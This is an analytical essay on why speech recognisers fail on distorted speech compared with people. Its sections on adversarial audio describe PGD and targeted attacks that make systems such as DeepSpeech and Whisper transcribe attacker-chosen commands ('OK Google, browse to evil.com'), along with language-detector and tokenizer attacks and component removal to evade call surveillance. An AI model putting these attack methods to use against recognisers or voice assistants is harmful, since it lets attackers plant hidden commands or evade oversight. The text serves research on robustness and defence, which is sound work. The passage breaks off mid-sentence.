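People also meet speech unlike any they have heard before, and they often understand it. Listeners can still follow the words when a recording is cut into 50-millisecond pieces and each piece is played backwards, although few of them can have heard anything like it. A gap in experience therefore can't be the whole reason recognisers fail on unusual speech. Another possible reason is that recognisers and people use different cues, which are features of the sound that help to identify a word.

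Speech contains more cues than people need to understand it. A recogniser can score well on ordinary recordings by using cues that listeners barely need, because training favours any detail that helps to predict the transcript. On this different-cues view, a failure depends on which parts of the sound an alteration removes or corrupts, whereas the missing-data view ties it to how much similar sound the training data contained.

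### Removing the faintest parts of the sound

The most direct test comes from Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. (The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.) They hypothesised that recognisers depend on components of speech that people don't need. They wanted to help callers evade automated surveillance of telephone calls, so they needed alterations that would defeat a recogniser while leaving the call easy to follow.

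They split a recording into components, dropped the weak ones and rebuilt the sound from the rest. One version of the method uses a discrete Fourier transform, which expresses a recording of $N$ measurements, $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$, as a sum of pure tones. The number

$$f_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

gives the strength and phase of tone $k$. Setting the weakest of these numbers to zero and reversing the transform produces a recording without those tones. The other version uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives its components from the recording itself instead of using fixed tones. Neither version requires access to the recogniser's parameters. However, the researchers did use the recogniser's output to decide how much to remove, since they wanted the smallest removal that would change the transcript. This puts their recordings somewhere between artificially processed speech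 and adversarial audio.

The researchers altered recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and tested five recognisers: two from Google, Facebook's Wit, an open-source version of Deep Speech 1, and Sphinx, an older system that makes little use of deep learning. To judge whether people could still understand a word, they measured the mean squared difference between the original and altered waveforms. They set the limit at the average difference introduced by GSM, a compression standard for mobile calls. They could make every recogniser fail on at least 85% of the words without exceeding that limit.

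This measure of comprehensibility favours the method. By Parseval's theorem, the difference between the original $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ depends only on the strength of the tones in the removed set $W$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(x_n-\hat{x}_n)^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k\in W}|f_k|^2$$

Removing the weakest tones keeps this sum as small as possible for the number of tones removed, whether or not those tones helped people understand the word. The consonants that distinguish "fin" from "thin" are both faint, so a small difference between waveforms doesn't guarantee that people can still tell such words apart. Only a listening test can show whether they can.

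When the researchers added white noise to 100 recordings of single words, Google's recogniser got only 35% of them wrong, even though the noisy recordings averaged 1.06 on an automatic measure of telephone quality that runs from 1 (bad) to 5. The recogniser often identified words correctly despite noise that would be obvious to any listener, but failed when faint components were removed. How bad an alteration sounds is evidently a poor guide to how much it harms recognition.

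The ranking of the systems partly supports both views. Google's telephone model, trained on call audio, was less affected by the removal than its standard model, and small models that Abdullah and colleagues trained on altered audio also became less sensitive to the alterations. Both results suggest that training data matters. But Sphinx did better than Deep Speech 1, and under singular spectrum analysis it did better than all the others as the distortion approached the limit. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that Sphinx's hand-designed features may be the reason.

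### Which sounds and which layers

To find out which speech sounds matter most, the researchers altered one phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the "ee" in "beet") at a time in 240 recorded sentences containing about 7,600 phonemes. With the Fourier version, altering a vowel caused errors more often than altering a consonant in every recogniser they tested. The relationship between formants, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, distinguishes one vowel from another. The researchers' explanation is that vowels are common and their formants are highly regular, so a recogniser may overfit to the exact pattern and fail when it changes slightly.

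They offer this only as a possibility, and there are others. Vowels are usually longer and louder than consonants, so altering one changes more of the recording. The version that used singular spectrum analysis also affected all phonemes about equally, whereas one might expect vowels to be vulnerable under both versions if overfitting to formants were the main weakness. Abdullah and colleagues think the two versions differ because many recognisers compute their own input with a Fourier transform, so removing Fourier components alters that input directly.

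Changing one phoneme, which lasted about 31 milliseconds on average, often changed the transcription of later words too. A listener who misses a vowel rarely loses the rest of the sentence. The average similarity between transcripts before and after the change, where 1 means they have the same words, was 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 for Deep Speech 1, 0.7 for Deep Speech 2 and 0.78 for Google's standard model. In one case Wit transcribed an eleven-word sentence about a dark suit and greasy wash water as "nope". Some of the damage must therefore come from how a recogniser uses earlier words to predict later ones.

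The researchers also looked inside a version of Deep Speech 2 trained on LibriSpeech. For each layer $l$ they compared the activations $h^l$ for an original recording $x$ with those for its altered copy $x^*$:

$$\Delta h^{l}=\frac{\lVert h^{l}(x)-h^{l}(x^*)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^{l}(x)\rVert_2}$$

The relative change was largest in the early convolutional layers, which extract features from the spectrogram, and shrank in the recurrent layers, which combine information over time. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers are the main source of the weakness. That would fit the different-cues view, because these layers determine which details of the sound reach the rest of the model. But a large change in a layer doesn't prove that the layer causes the error. White noise might change the same layers just as much without changing the transcript, and Abdullah and colleagues didn't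 test this.

### What listeners made of the altered audio

Abdullah and colleagues recruited people online for the listening test and played each of them a conversation of about a minute over the telephone. Only some parts of it had gone through the removal. The listeners, who didn't know this, typed what they heard. A response scored 1 if it matched the original phoneme for phoneme and 0 otherwise. Among the 61 people left after exclusions, mean accuracy was 0.98 on the original audio and 0.90 on the altered audio, with $p=0.024$. The researchers had chosen a significance threshold of 0.01, so they counted the difference as not significant and concluded that the alterations "create no obstacle for human comprehension".

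The conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The failure rate rose from about 2% to about 10%, and the reported statistics give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15 percentage points for the loss of accuracy. A strict significance threshold is sensible when researchers want to claim an effect, but Abdullah and colleagues wanted to claim there was none, which a strict threshold makes easier to conclude.

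The evidence that the alterations harmed comprehension is also thin. The published averages and test statistic fit a result in which one listener failed on both kinds of audio, five failed only on the altered audio and nobody failed only on the original. An exact test on those five cases would give a p-value of about 0.06. In a breakdown by speaker, which doesn't quite match the 0.90 average, all the errors on altered audio occurred with the male voice. The study is too small to show whether the removal has no effect on listeners or makes one in seven of them mishear.

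Still, most listeners transcribed the altered passages correctly, while a recogniser turned "How's work going?" into "posmothdro?". The difference is large, though its exact size is unknown, and two features of the design exaggerate it. The listeners heard everyday conversation, in which a phrase like "How are you?" is easy to guess, whereas the main test of the recognisers used isolated words. The researchers also adjusted the removal until a recogniser failed, but did not look for alterations that people would get wrong and the recogniser would get right.

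Abdullah and colleagues list earlier attacks that alter audio so that it sounds like noise to a person but a recogniser still transcribes the intended command. Vaidya and colleagues demonstrated this in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), and Abdullah did so with other colleagues in 2019. It is possible in principle because a recogniser's input leaves out some of the sound, including its phase, so two recordings that sound very different to a person can give the model similar input. This is awkward for the missing-data view, on which recognisers should do badly with unfamiliar sounds, because here the recogniser succeeds on a strange sound and the person fails. How completely people fail is less certain, because researchers can often probe a machine's perception by direct and explicit measures, which *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) points out is harder with people. A listener who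 can't write down a garbled command might still be able to pick it out from two alternatives.

### Speech taken apart and rebuilt

Hearing researchers have long used resynthesised speech to find out how little of the sound people need. To make noise-vocoded speech, a program splits a recording into frequency bands, or channels, and measures how the loudness of each one rises and falls. It then imposes these slow changes on noise in the same bands and adds the bands together. This removes the pitch and most of the detail within each band. The result sounds "like a harsh whisper", according to a description quoted in *Lexico-semantic and acoustic-phonetic processes in the perception of noise-vocoded speech* (McGettigan, Rosen and Scott, 2014). Noise-vocoded speech simulates the sound of a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve through a small number of electrodes.

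Sine-wave speech is even barer, with just three pure tones that follow the changing frequency and strength of the formants, as *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* explains. Nothing in it resembles a voice, yet people can learn to understand it, so the sounds removed were not essential to them.

Recognisers can do very badly on the same material. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) compared Whisper with a model that had learned to identify the speaker as well as the words. Whisper did slightly better on vocoded speech with 16 or 64 channels, but much worse with one or four, where its character error rate reached almost 200%. The other model also generalised better to sine-wave speech. The researchers had predicted this because they expected that learning about voices and words together would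 give the model a more human-like representation of speech.

An error rate near 200% means that Whisper wrote a lot of text that nobody had said. When the same researchers mixed the speech with eight other voices at an SNR of −10 dB, Whisper's character error rate was about 300% and the other model's was about 100%, which is what a blank transcript would score. So some of that model's apparent robustness may come from writing less when the sound is unintelligible. One-channel vocoded speech is also an unfair test of which cues anyone relies on, because it preserves only the overall loudness from moment to moment. The four-channel condition is more informative, since people can understand a good deal of such speech, at least with practice.

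Recognising vocoded speech depends on more than hearing. In *Serial Recall Predicts Vocoded Sentence Recognition Across Spectral Resolutions*, 32 young adults repeated sentences vocoded with 4, 8 and 16 channels and took tests of memory, attention and intelligence. Their memory for sequences predicted how well they recognised the sentences. A person who follows vocoded speech may be holding uncertain sounds in memory until the rest of the sentence clarifies them, which isn't the same as using different cues.

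### Chopped, silenced and repackaged speech

A single kind of distortion can't show whether people and machines generally use speech in the same way, so Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, ran a family of classic listening experiments on four recognisers. The models were all trained on LibriSpeech but differed in design, and included wav2vec 2.0, which works directly on the waveform. On unaltered recordings they got about 80% of the words right, well short of the best recognisers. The researchers compared the shape of each model's error curve with curves from published human studies rather than testing new listeners.

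Most of the models' performance curves matched people's. Reversing short pieces of the recording had little effect on either group until the pieces were longer than about 50 milliseconds, when performance declined. Shuffling the measurements within each piece made speech unrecognisable to both once the pieces reached about 2 milliseconds. Both tolerated some speeding up and slowing down, and coped better with slow speech than with fast. The models also resembled people on "mosaic" speech, the acoustic equivalent of a pixelated photograph, and on hybrids that combine the slow changes of speech with the fine detail of noise.

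These similarities count against a simple version of either view. Nobody had trained the models on reversed or shuffled speech, so a training gap doesn't always cause a failure. Such close agreement would also be surprising if recognisers depended on quite different cues from people. However, Adolfi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the agreement. Information in speech is concentrated at certain timescales, and any system that uses this information will perform worse when an alteration destroys it, even if the system works nothing like human hearing.

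People and the four models performed differently when the researchers replaced half of the recording with regular bursts of noise or silence. People do moderately badly when the bursts are long, because whole words disappear, and recover almost completely when the bursts are of intermediate length. They do worst with somewhat shorter bursts and improve slightly with the shortest. The models' results also differed from one another. Wav2vec 2.0 came closest to the human pattern, though its scores still differed from people's.

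The models failed most clearly on "repackaged" speech. Repackaging speeds up each short piece of a recording without changing its pitch, then inserts a silence after it. If it compresses 250 milliseconds of speech to 125 and adds 125 milliseconds of silence, the recording regains its original length. The silences contain no information about the words, yet they help people a great deal. People make fewer errors as the silences approach the length that restores the original timing, and more again as the silences grow beyond it. All four models made more errors as the silences grew longer, at every combination of settings the researchers tried.

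One explanation for the human result is that brain rhythms divide speech into stretches of roughly a syllable, and the silences realign those stretches with the rhythms. Another is that the silences restore the usual spacing of loud and quiet moments. Adolfi and colleagues argue that current recognisers lack mechanisms of this kind and that different training or larger models would not make up for the lack. Their experiment can't establish that, because all four models were trained on the same audiobooks. Audiobooks contain hardly any speech that stops several times a second, so the training data could explain the models' failure as easily as a shared design flaw could. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest adding such distortions to the training data to make models more robust in practice. If that produced the human curve, their argument about design would fail.

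The result may also have more to do with processing time than with cues. Listeners have to process speech as it arrives, and a pause gives them time to catch up. The models in this test had the whole recording at once, so extra time was no use to them.

*The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Weerts, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence about particular cues. It compares three recognisers with people on standard hearing tests, which included clipped speech, competing talkers, and speech with parts of its spectrum or rhythm removed. Some recognisers resembled people on some tests, but all of them differed from people in how well they recognised speech with an altered spectrum and in their use of two cues, periodicity and temporal fine structure. Periodicity is the regular repetition of the vocal folds' pulses, which people hear as pitch, and temporal fine structure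 is the rapid vibration within each frequency band.

A difference in fine structure is unsurprising, because many recognisers represent sound as a spectrogram, which discards the phase and, with it, much of the fine timing. More training data cannot teach a model to use information that its input lacks. But Weerts and colleagues also found that newer and more accurate recognisers tended to match people better, which suggests that at least some of the differences are temporary.

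People also use the speed of the surrounding speech to identify a word, and recognisers may not. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the sentence "I heard them say…" followed by a word halfway between "pill" and "peel", with the speed of each 100-millisecond stretch varied at random. Slower speech well before the word made them hear "pill", which has the shorter vowel, while slower speech just before it made them hear "peel". The pattern was nearly the same for native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese. Native English speakers ignored speed when the word was clear but used it in difficult conditions.

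*I Know You're Listening* (2025) reports a related test of Whisper on 72 synthesised phrases in which the context gave no clue to the key word. Whisper got 21.4% of the key words wrong, compared with the 5 to 10% expected from its usual performance. Its pattern of errors on such vowels didn't match that of people listening in a second language. This may mean Whisper makes less use of duration, but a test of one recogniser with a synthetic voice is limited evidence.

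Agreement between people and models is easier to find at the level of individual speech sounds. In *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models* (2020), 91 American listeners heard two different sounds and then said which one a third sound matched. The pairs that people found easy or hard to distinguish tended to be easy or hard for several types of model too.

### Where machines match or beat people

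Recognisers often do about as well as people in poor conditions, which one might not expect if they depended on fragile cues that people don't need. Radford and colleagues gave 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. One service, which combined people with software, had a word error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. The four that used only people had error rates lower than Whisper's by a fraction of a point.

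Results in noise are similar. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) summarises a study by Patman and Chodroff in which a later version of Whisper outperformed native English listeners in most kinds of noise and equalled them in pub noise. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study adds that this version was trained on the equivalent of more than 500 years of continuous speech, whereas people reach the same level in a few years. When listeners couldn't make out a sentence, they tended to write down fragments, while Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish and Whisper filled the gaps with fluent but wrong text.

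Human performance also varies between listeners, so "people" is not a single standard. Aldholmi played Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft to 20 listeners with normal sight and hearing, 10 blind listeners and 10 with hearing loss. At the highest noise level, the error rates on commands were 32% for the sighted listeners with normal hearing, 11% for the blind listeners, 49% for those with hearing loss and 25% for Whisper. These figures cover commands alone because most of the overall error rates in the paper appear to be sums of the rates for two sentence types, not averages. In English, too, modern recognisers range from normal to mildly impaired by human standards, according to Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise*.

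The most useful comparison for the different-cues view involves speech enhancement, software that removes noise from recordings. It often leaves artefacts, unnatural traces of processing that neither people nor recognisers encounter much in ordinary speech. In *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed English recordings that were clean, noisy or processed by one of five enhancement systems. The noisy versions had SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. Listeners could pause and replay the audio. The table gives word accuracy (100% minus the WER) for the systems that helped listeners most (NCSN++M) and least (SGMSE+).

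| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 64.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

Enhancement made the noisy speech harder to understand for people, and also for Whisper and Parakeet, which had been trained on very large and noisy collections. QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, which suffered far more from the noise, generally did better with enhancement. Across the conditions, Whisper's average accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as people's did, with correlations of 0.97 or more, compared with 0.74 for QuartzNet and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. These correlations are rough because there were only seven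 conditions.

De Oliveira and colleagues write that Whisper and Parakeet outperformed people in all settings. That is true of the larger models, but Whisper Base was less accurate than people in three of the seven conditions. The averages also overstate Whisper's accuracy, because the researchers counted any accuracy below zero as zero. Unlike human transcribers, Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much on a larger set of recordings that its accuracy fell as low as −2,061%.

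With these reservations, the study weakens the different-cues view as a general account. The recognisers with the broadest training behaved most like people, so narrow training data may explain at least part of the earlier difference. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that Whisper and Parakeet did worse on enhanced speech than on noisy speech because their training data contained noise but few enhancement artefacts. That is possible, but people also did worse on enhanced speech, and a simpler explanation covers both results. Enhancement can destroy parts of the speech along with the noise, so neither a person nor a machine can use them. Whisper and Parakeet also differ from the older models in design, since both have decoders that learn which words tend to follow which.

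### How quickly people learn

The different-cues view began with the observation that people understand speech unlike any they have heard. Defenders of the missing-data view can challenge this observation, because few distortions are completely new to an adult who has heard whispers, bad telephone lines, voices through walls, and people with colds or full mouths. Noise-vocoded speech sounds like a harsh whisper, so it may be more familiar to a listener than to a recogniser trained on few whispers. The 500 years of speech used to train a recogniser don't refute this argument, because the amount of speech doesn't indicate how varied it was.

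People also learn during an experiment. *Perceptual Learning of Noise-Vocoded Speech Under Divided Attention* reports that listeners can improve significantly within five trials on vocoded speech, fast speech, unfamiliar accents and noise, typically gaining about 30% in accuracy or responding faster. Exposure alone is enough to produce this learning. The effect is so strong with sine-wave speech that researchers can make the same recordings intelligible to one group and not to another by giving only the first group a little practice. An average over a whole session therefore combines what listeners could do at first with what they learned during the session. A recogniser's parameters normally stay fixed throughout a test, although some researchers, including Fang and colleagues, let models adapt to the recordings they are transcribing.

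Human learning has limits similar to those of machines. Banai, Karawani and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences*, found that people quickly learned to follow artificially speeded-up speech and retained the skill, but the learning was specific to the material they had heard. According to the review *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders*, learning is strongest when the speaker stays the same, and it carries over to new speakers if listeners have heard many people with the same characteristic, such as an accent. Developers of recognisers have long collected varied data on the same principle.

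This reply is strong, but the missing-data view still needs revising. If people can adapt to new sounds after five sentences and a recogniser needs hours of speech, part of the recogniser's problem is that it learns slowly. Rapid learning also can't explain why most listeners in the component-removal study coped with short altered passages scattered through a single phone call.

### What a fair comparison would control

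A fairer test would give people and recognisers the same recordings and score their transcripts in the same way. The sentences should be hard to guess, so that knowledge of language can't stand in for hearing. The listeners should be native speakers with known hearing ability, and the results should show how much they vary. The number of replays also matters, because everyday listeners rarely get a second chance. De Oliveira and colleagues and Aldholmi both let people listen repeatedly, which Aldholmi justifies on the grounds that a recogniser has the whole recording available. The researchers should also choose the alterations without reference to either side's errors, or search equally hard for alterations that defeat people and ones that defeat machines.

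Experience is the hardest thing to control. Researchers could compare listeners' accuracy on their first distorted sentence, before they have had time to learn, with that of an unadapted recogniser. They could then give both the same twenty distorted sentences with transcripts, fine-tuning the recogniser on them, and test both on new speakers. If the recogniser caught up, lack of exposure would explain most of the original difference. If it didn't, they could train it on far more speech with the same distortion. Success would then suggest that the recogniser could use the remaining cues but learned them slowly, while continued failure on speech that people understood would be good evidence that its design kept it from using them.

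## The case that adversarial audio is a separate problem

On the view that adversarial audio is a separate problem, broader training data won't reliably stop an attacker who searches for a particular model's errors. Training on random samples, however broad, teaches a model to do well on average, but an attacker needs only one input close to the original recording that the model transcribes wrongly.

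Noise found by searching does much more harm than random noise because a recording contains so many values that can be changed. A five-second recording in Whisper's format has 80,000 measurements, and faint noise moves each of them up or down a little. When the noise is random, most of the small effects on the output cancel out, but an attacker can search for changes whose effects add up.

Researchers often treat the two problems separately. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), for example, has one category for a model's stability under noise, reverberation and accents and another for its resistance to deliberate manipulation.

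### The average and the worst case

Let $\delta$ be a sound added to a recording $x$ with transcript $y$. Augmentation with random noise lowers the average loss over a distribution $G$ of added sounds, whereas an attacker who only wants errors looks for the highest loss that any sufficiently small $\delta$ can cause:

$$\text{average: }\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim G}\big[\ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{worst case: }\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)$$

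Here $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the added sound and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. A low average guarantees little about the worst case, just as it guarantees little about a rare kind of speech such as whispering.

Researchers usually estimate the worst case with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient shows how the loss would change if each measurement in the recording rose slightly. The program repeatedly changes the measurements in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$, the program reduces it to the limit, a step called projection. Researchers measure the size of the change, $\delta$, in two main ways. The 2-norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it amounts to setting a minimum SNR. The infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single measurement.

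In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied how hard it is to find adversarial inputs for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each of several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the allowed distance of the image. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar and well above the loss at a random point. Harmful inputs were therefore easy to find by following the gradient, even though random sampling would seldom produce one.

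They also proposed training against the worst case directly:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the program chooses each alteration to make the current model perform worse, whereas ordinary augmentation draws alterations at random.

### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

PGD in this form is untargeted, meaning that any error will do. A targeted attack has to produce a particular sentence, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, looked for the smallest change that makes a recogniser output a target sentence $t$:

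$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\ell_\theta(x+\delta,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

The first term keeps the added sound quiet. The second is the recogniser's own training loss, computed with the attacker's sentence in place of the true transcript, so it is low when the model assigns that sentence a high probability. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. The constraint limits the peak level of the added sound, in decibels relative to the peak of the recording. Lowering this limit, $\tau$, until no solution can be found gives a change close to the smallest possible.

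According to The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, an attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data, whereas training does the reverse. Both use the same gradients, so the attacker needs the model's parameters, which makes this a white-box attack.

Carlini and Wagner added quiet sound to 100 recordings to make Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC model, transcribe them as sentences the researchers had chosen. They tried ten wrong sentences for each recording and succeeded every time. The added sound was on average 31 dB below the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make the model transcribe speech as nothing at all, or transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence, which is hard to describe as a failure on a difficult kind of speech.

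Their altered recordings were fragile, however. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that most of them stopped producing the target sentence after the addition of random noise too faint to hear. The recordings also didn't work when played through a loudspeaker. If the model failed on a whole region of unfamiliar sound, we would expect slightly different versions of a recording to produce the same failure. But an exact sentence is easy to disrupt, and a recording that no longer produces the target may still produce the wrong words. Later attacks are also sturdier. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which attacks language models that take spoken input, found that its added sounds still worked after a little random noise and lost their effect gradually as the noise approached their own size.

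### Whisper in noise and under attack

DeepSpeech was trained on far less varied speech than Whisper was, so narrow training might explain its weakness. Olivier and Raj (2022) tested this in *There is more than one kind of robustness* by attacking the first Whisper models and, for comparison, a model from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain that was trained only on LibriSpeech. They had full access to each model and ran untargeted PGD attacks on 75 clean LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives word error rates for the SpeechBrain model and the multilingual versions of Whisper.

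| Model | Parameters | No added sound | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
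| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

In white noise as strong as the speech, Whisper small had an error rate of 52.0%, compared with 89.1% for the SpeechBrain model. Under attack at 35 dB, their error rates were nearly equal, at 75.4% and 75.9%. The attack raised Whisper large's error rate from 1.6% to 45.3%. At 35 dB, the added sound has about one three-thousandth of the power of the white noise, yet it caused more errors in every Whisper model in the table. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training made it no more robust to untargeted attacks than a similar model trained on less data.

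That conclusion is broadly right but a little too strong. The English-only version of Whisper small had an error rate of 67.2% at 35 dB, almost nine points lower than the SpeechBrain model's, though it is also a bigger model. The test used only 75 recordings. If error rates on single recordings vary by about 30 points, which is a guess, an average over 75 has a standard error of three or four points, so a modest benefit from broad data could easily go undetected. The recordings came from the corpus the SpeechBrain model was trained on, but that was true of the white noise test as well, where Whisper small's error rate was 37 points lower.

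The two problems aren't completely separate in the table either. The five Whisper models rank in the same order in noise as under attack. They all learned from the same corpus, so the order presumably reflects their size. Even that is uncertain, because an attack only gives a lower limit on how badly a model can fail, and the search may have worked less well on the larger models.

Olivier and Raj used 17 recordings for the targeted attack, which takes much longer to compute. They modified Carlini and Wagner's method, since the original version worked poorly on Whisper, and borrowed the target phrase "OK Google, browse to evil.com". An attack counted as a success only if the model's output matched the target exactly. It succeeded on all 17 recordings with the SpeechBrain model, on 13 to 17 with the English-only Whisper models, and on 9 to 14 with the multilingual ones.

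Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks, but the evidence is slight. The attack succeeded on 9 recordings with Whisper small and on 14 with its English-only counterpart. The figures for the two largest models also conflict with the paper's rule that a successful attack must have an SNR above 30 dB. The attacks counted as successful averaged 29.5 dB for Whisper medium and 26.6 dB for Whisper large, so some of them must have broken the rule. The reported success rate of 14 in 17 for Whisper large is therefore too high.

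They call the added sounds nearly imperceptible but report no listening test. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) points out that an SNR for a whole recording doesn't guarantee that a change is inaudible. A faint hiss that nobody notices under a vowel might be obvious in the pause after it. Still, a sound 35 dB below the speech seems very unlikely to stop anyone from following the words, and intelligibility is what matters for a comparison with people.

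### Attacking the language detector

A multilingual Whisper model identifies the language of a recording before transcribing it, unless the user specifies one. Olivier and Raj attacked only this step. They took 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages and added sound at 45 dB to make Whisper medium detect English, Tagalog or Serbian. The error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and to 75% or more in some cases for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For Italian and English, which Whisper's training data covers much better, it rose by 16 to 60 points (except for English speech with English as the target, where it did not change).

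The amount of training data clearly matters to these results, but it seems to determine how much harm a wrong language label does rather than whether an attacker can cause one. The attack succeeded in a large majority of cases, including in languages with plenty of data.

They also used 70 sentences to compute a single 30-second sound meant to make the model detect Serbian in any recording. At almost 40 dB, it raised error rates by 20 to 40 points in all the languages, on sentences not used to compute it. This result supports the separate-problem view less clearly, because a developer could add a fixed sound to the training data like any other noise, though an attacker could then compute a new one.

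### Random noise as a defence

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a recording before the model transcribes it, to try to mask the attacker's carefully chosen changes. Whisper transcribes noisy audio well, so Olivier and Raj expected it to suit this defence. They tested the defence on Whisper base at two noise levels.

| Whisper base | No attack | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
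| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Weaker noise (σ = 0.02) | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Stronger noise (σ = 0.03) | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise undid most of the damage but nearly tripled the error rate on ordinary recordings, which make up almost all of a recogniser's input. The stronger noise was worse in every column. Olivier and Raj don't specify whether their attack averaged over many draws of the noise to account for the defence. If it didn't, a better attack might do more damage. The mathematical guarantee behind smoothing covers only changes with a limited 2-norm.

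The defence's partial success means that broad training data can help indirectly. The defence leaves the recogniser to handle noise instead of worst-case audio, and training on varied recordings prepares it well for noise.

### Attacks on newer recognisers

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) still attacked Whisper, this time to suppress part of a transcript, and found that a low-pass filter might work as a defence. Many newer speech recognition systems have a different structure, in which a front end called a tokenizer turns sound into units for a language model to process.

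In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked that front end. They searched for added sounds that would disrupt three speech encoders and a simple spectral summary at once, without using the systems they meant to fool. They report that the attacks transferred well to recent recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR and GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, an OpenAI model whose parameters are not public.

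The controls are more informative here than the attack itself. The attack raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a model trained mostly on untranscribed speech, to 192.84%. Random noise of the same energy gave 9.83%, and the attack's own added sound, shifted in time against the speech, gave 13.92%. The shifted sound was just as loud and had essentially the same frequencies. If HuBERT failed because its training data lacked that kind of sound, the shift should hardly have mattered. Instead, the harm depended on how the added sound lined up with this particular recording. However, HuBERT was one of the encoders used in the search, so the figures illustrate how effective an attack can be when the search has access to the model, not how well attacks transfer to other models.

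Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alter a learned representation of the speech instead of adding separate noise. They then rebuild the sound with a vocoder, a network that turns such representations back into audio. Recordings prepared using only Whisper small gave an error rate of 52.96% on Whisper large and about 40% on two CTC models. The attack is new, but these recognisers are older. The errors count as adversarial only if listeners still hear the original words, which is less obvious for a rebuilt recording than for one with a faint hiss added.

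### Is every adversarial input a training gap?

Someone who holds the missing-data view can reply that adversarial recordings were also absent from the training data, so the remedy is to add them. A reader proposed this in January 2018 in a comment on Language Log's *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text*. Another commenter replied that this had helped with images, but that attackers could switch to a different method of generating examples, in "a game of endless whack-a-mole".

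The answer can't be dismissed, since nothing in ordinary training penalises a model for failing on such inputs. But every recording a recogniser processes in use is new to it, so newness alone doesn't explain a failure. If a gap is defined as whatever the model gets wrong, every failure comes from a gap by definition. Defenders of the claim have to describe the missing kind of sound in advance, without referring to the model's errors, as with reverberant speech.

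One candidate description of adversarial audio is speech with a very faint added sound. This is accurate, but recognisers do well on almost all recordings that fit it, as the random noise in Zhang and colleagues' experiment illustrates. Hundreds of thousands of hours of internet audio must also contain plenty of faint hiss and hum.

The other candidate is the set of sounds that a search finds. Here the trouble is that the result of the search depends on the model:

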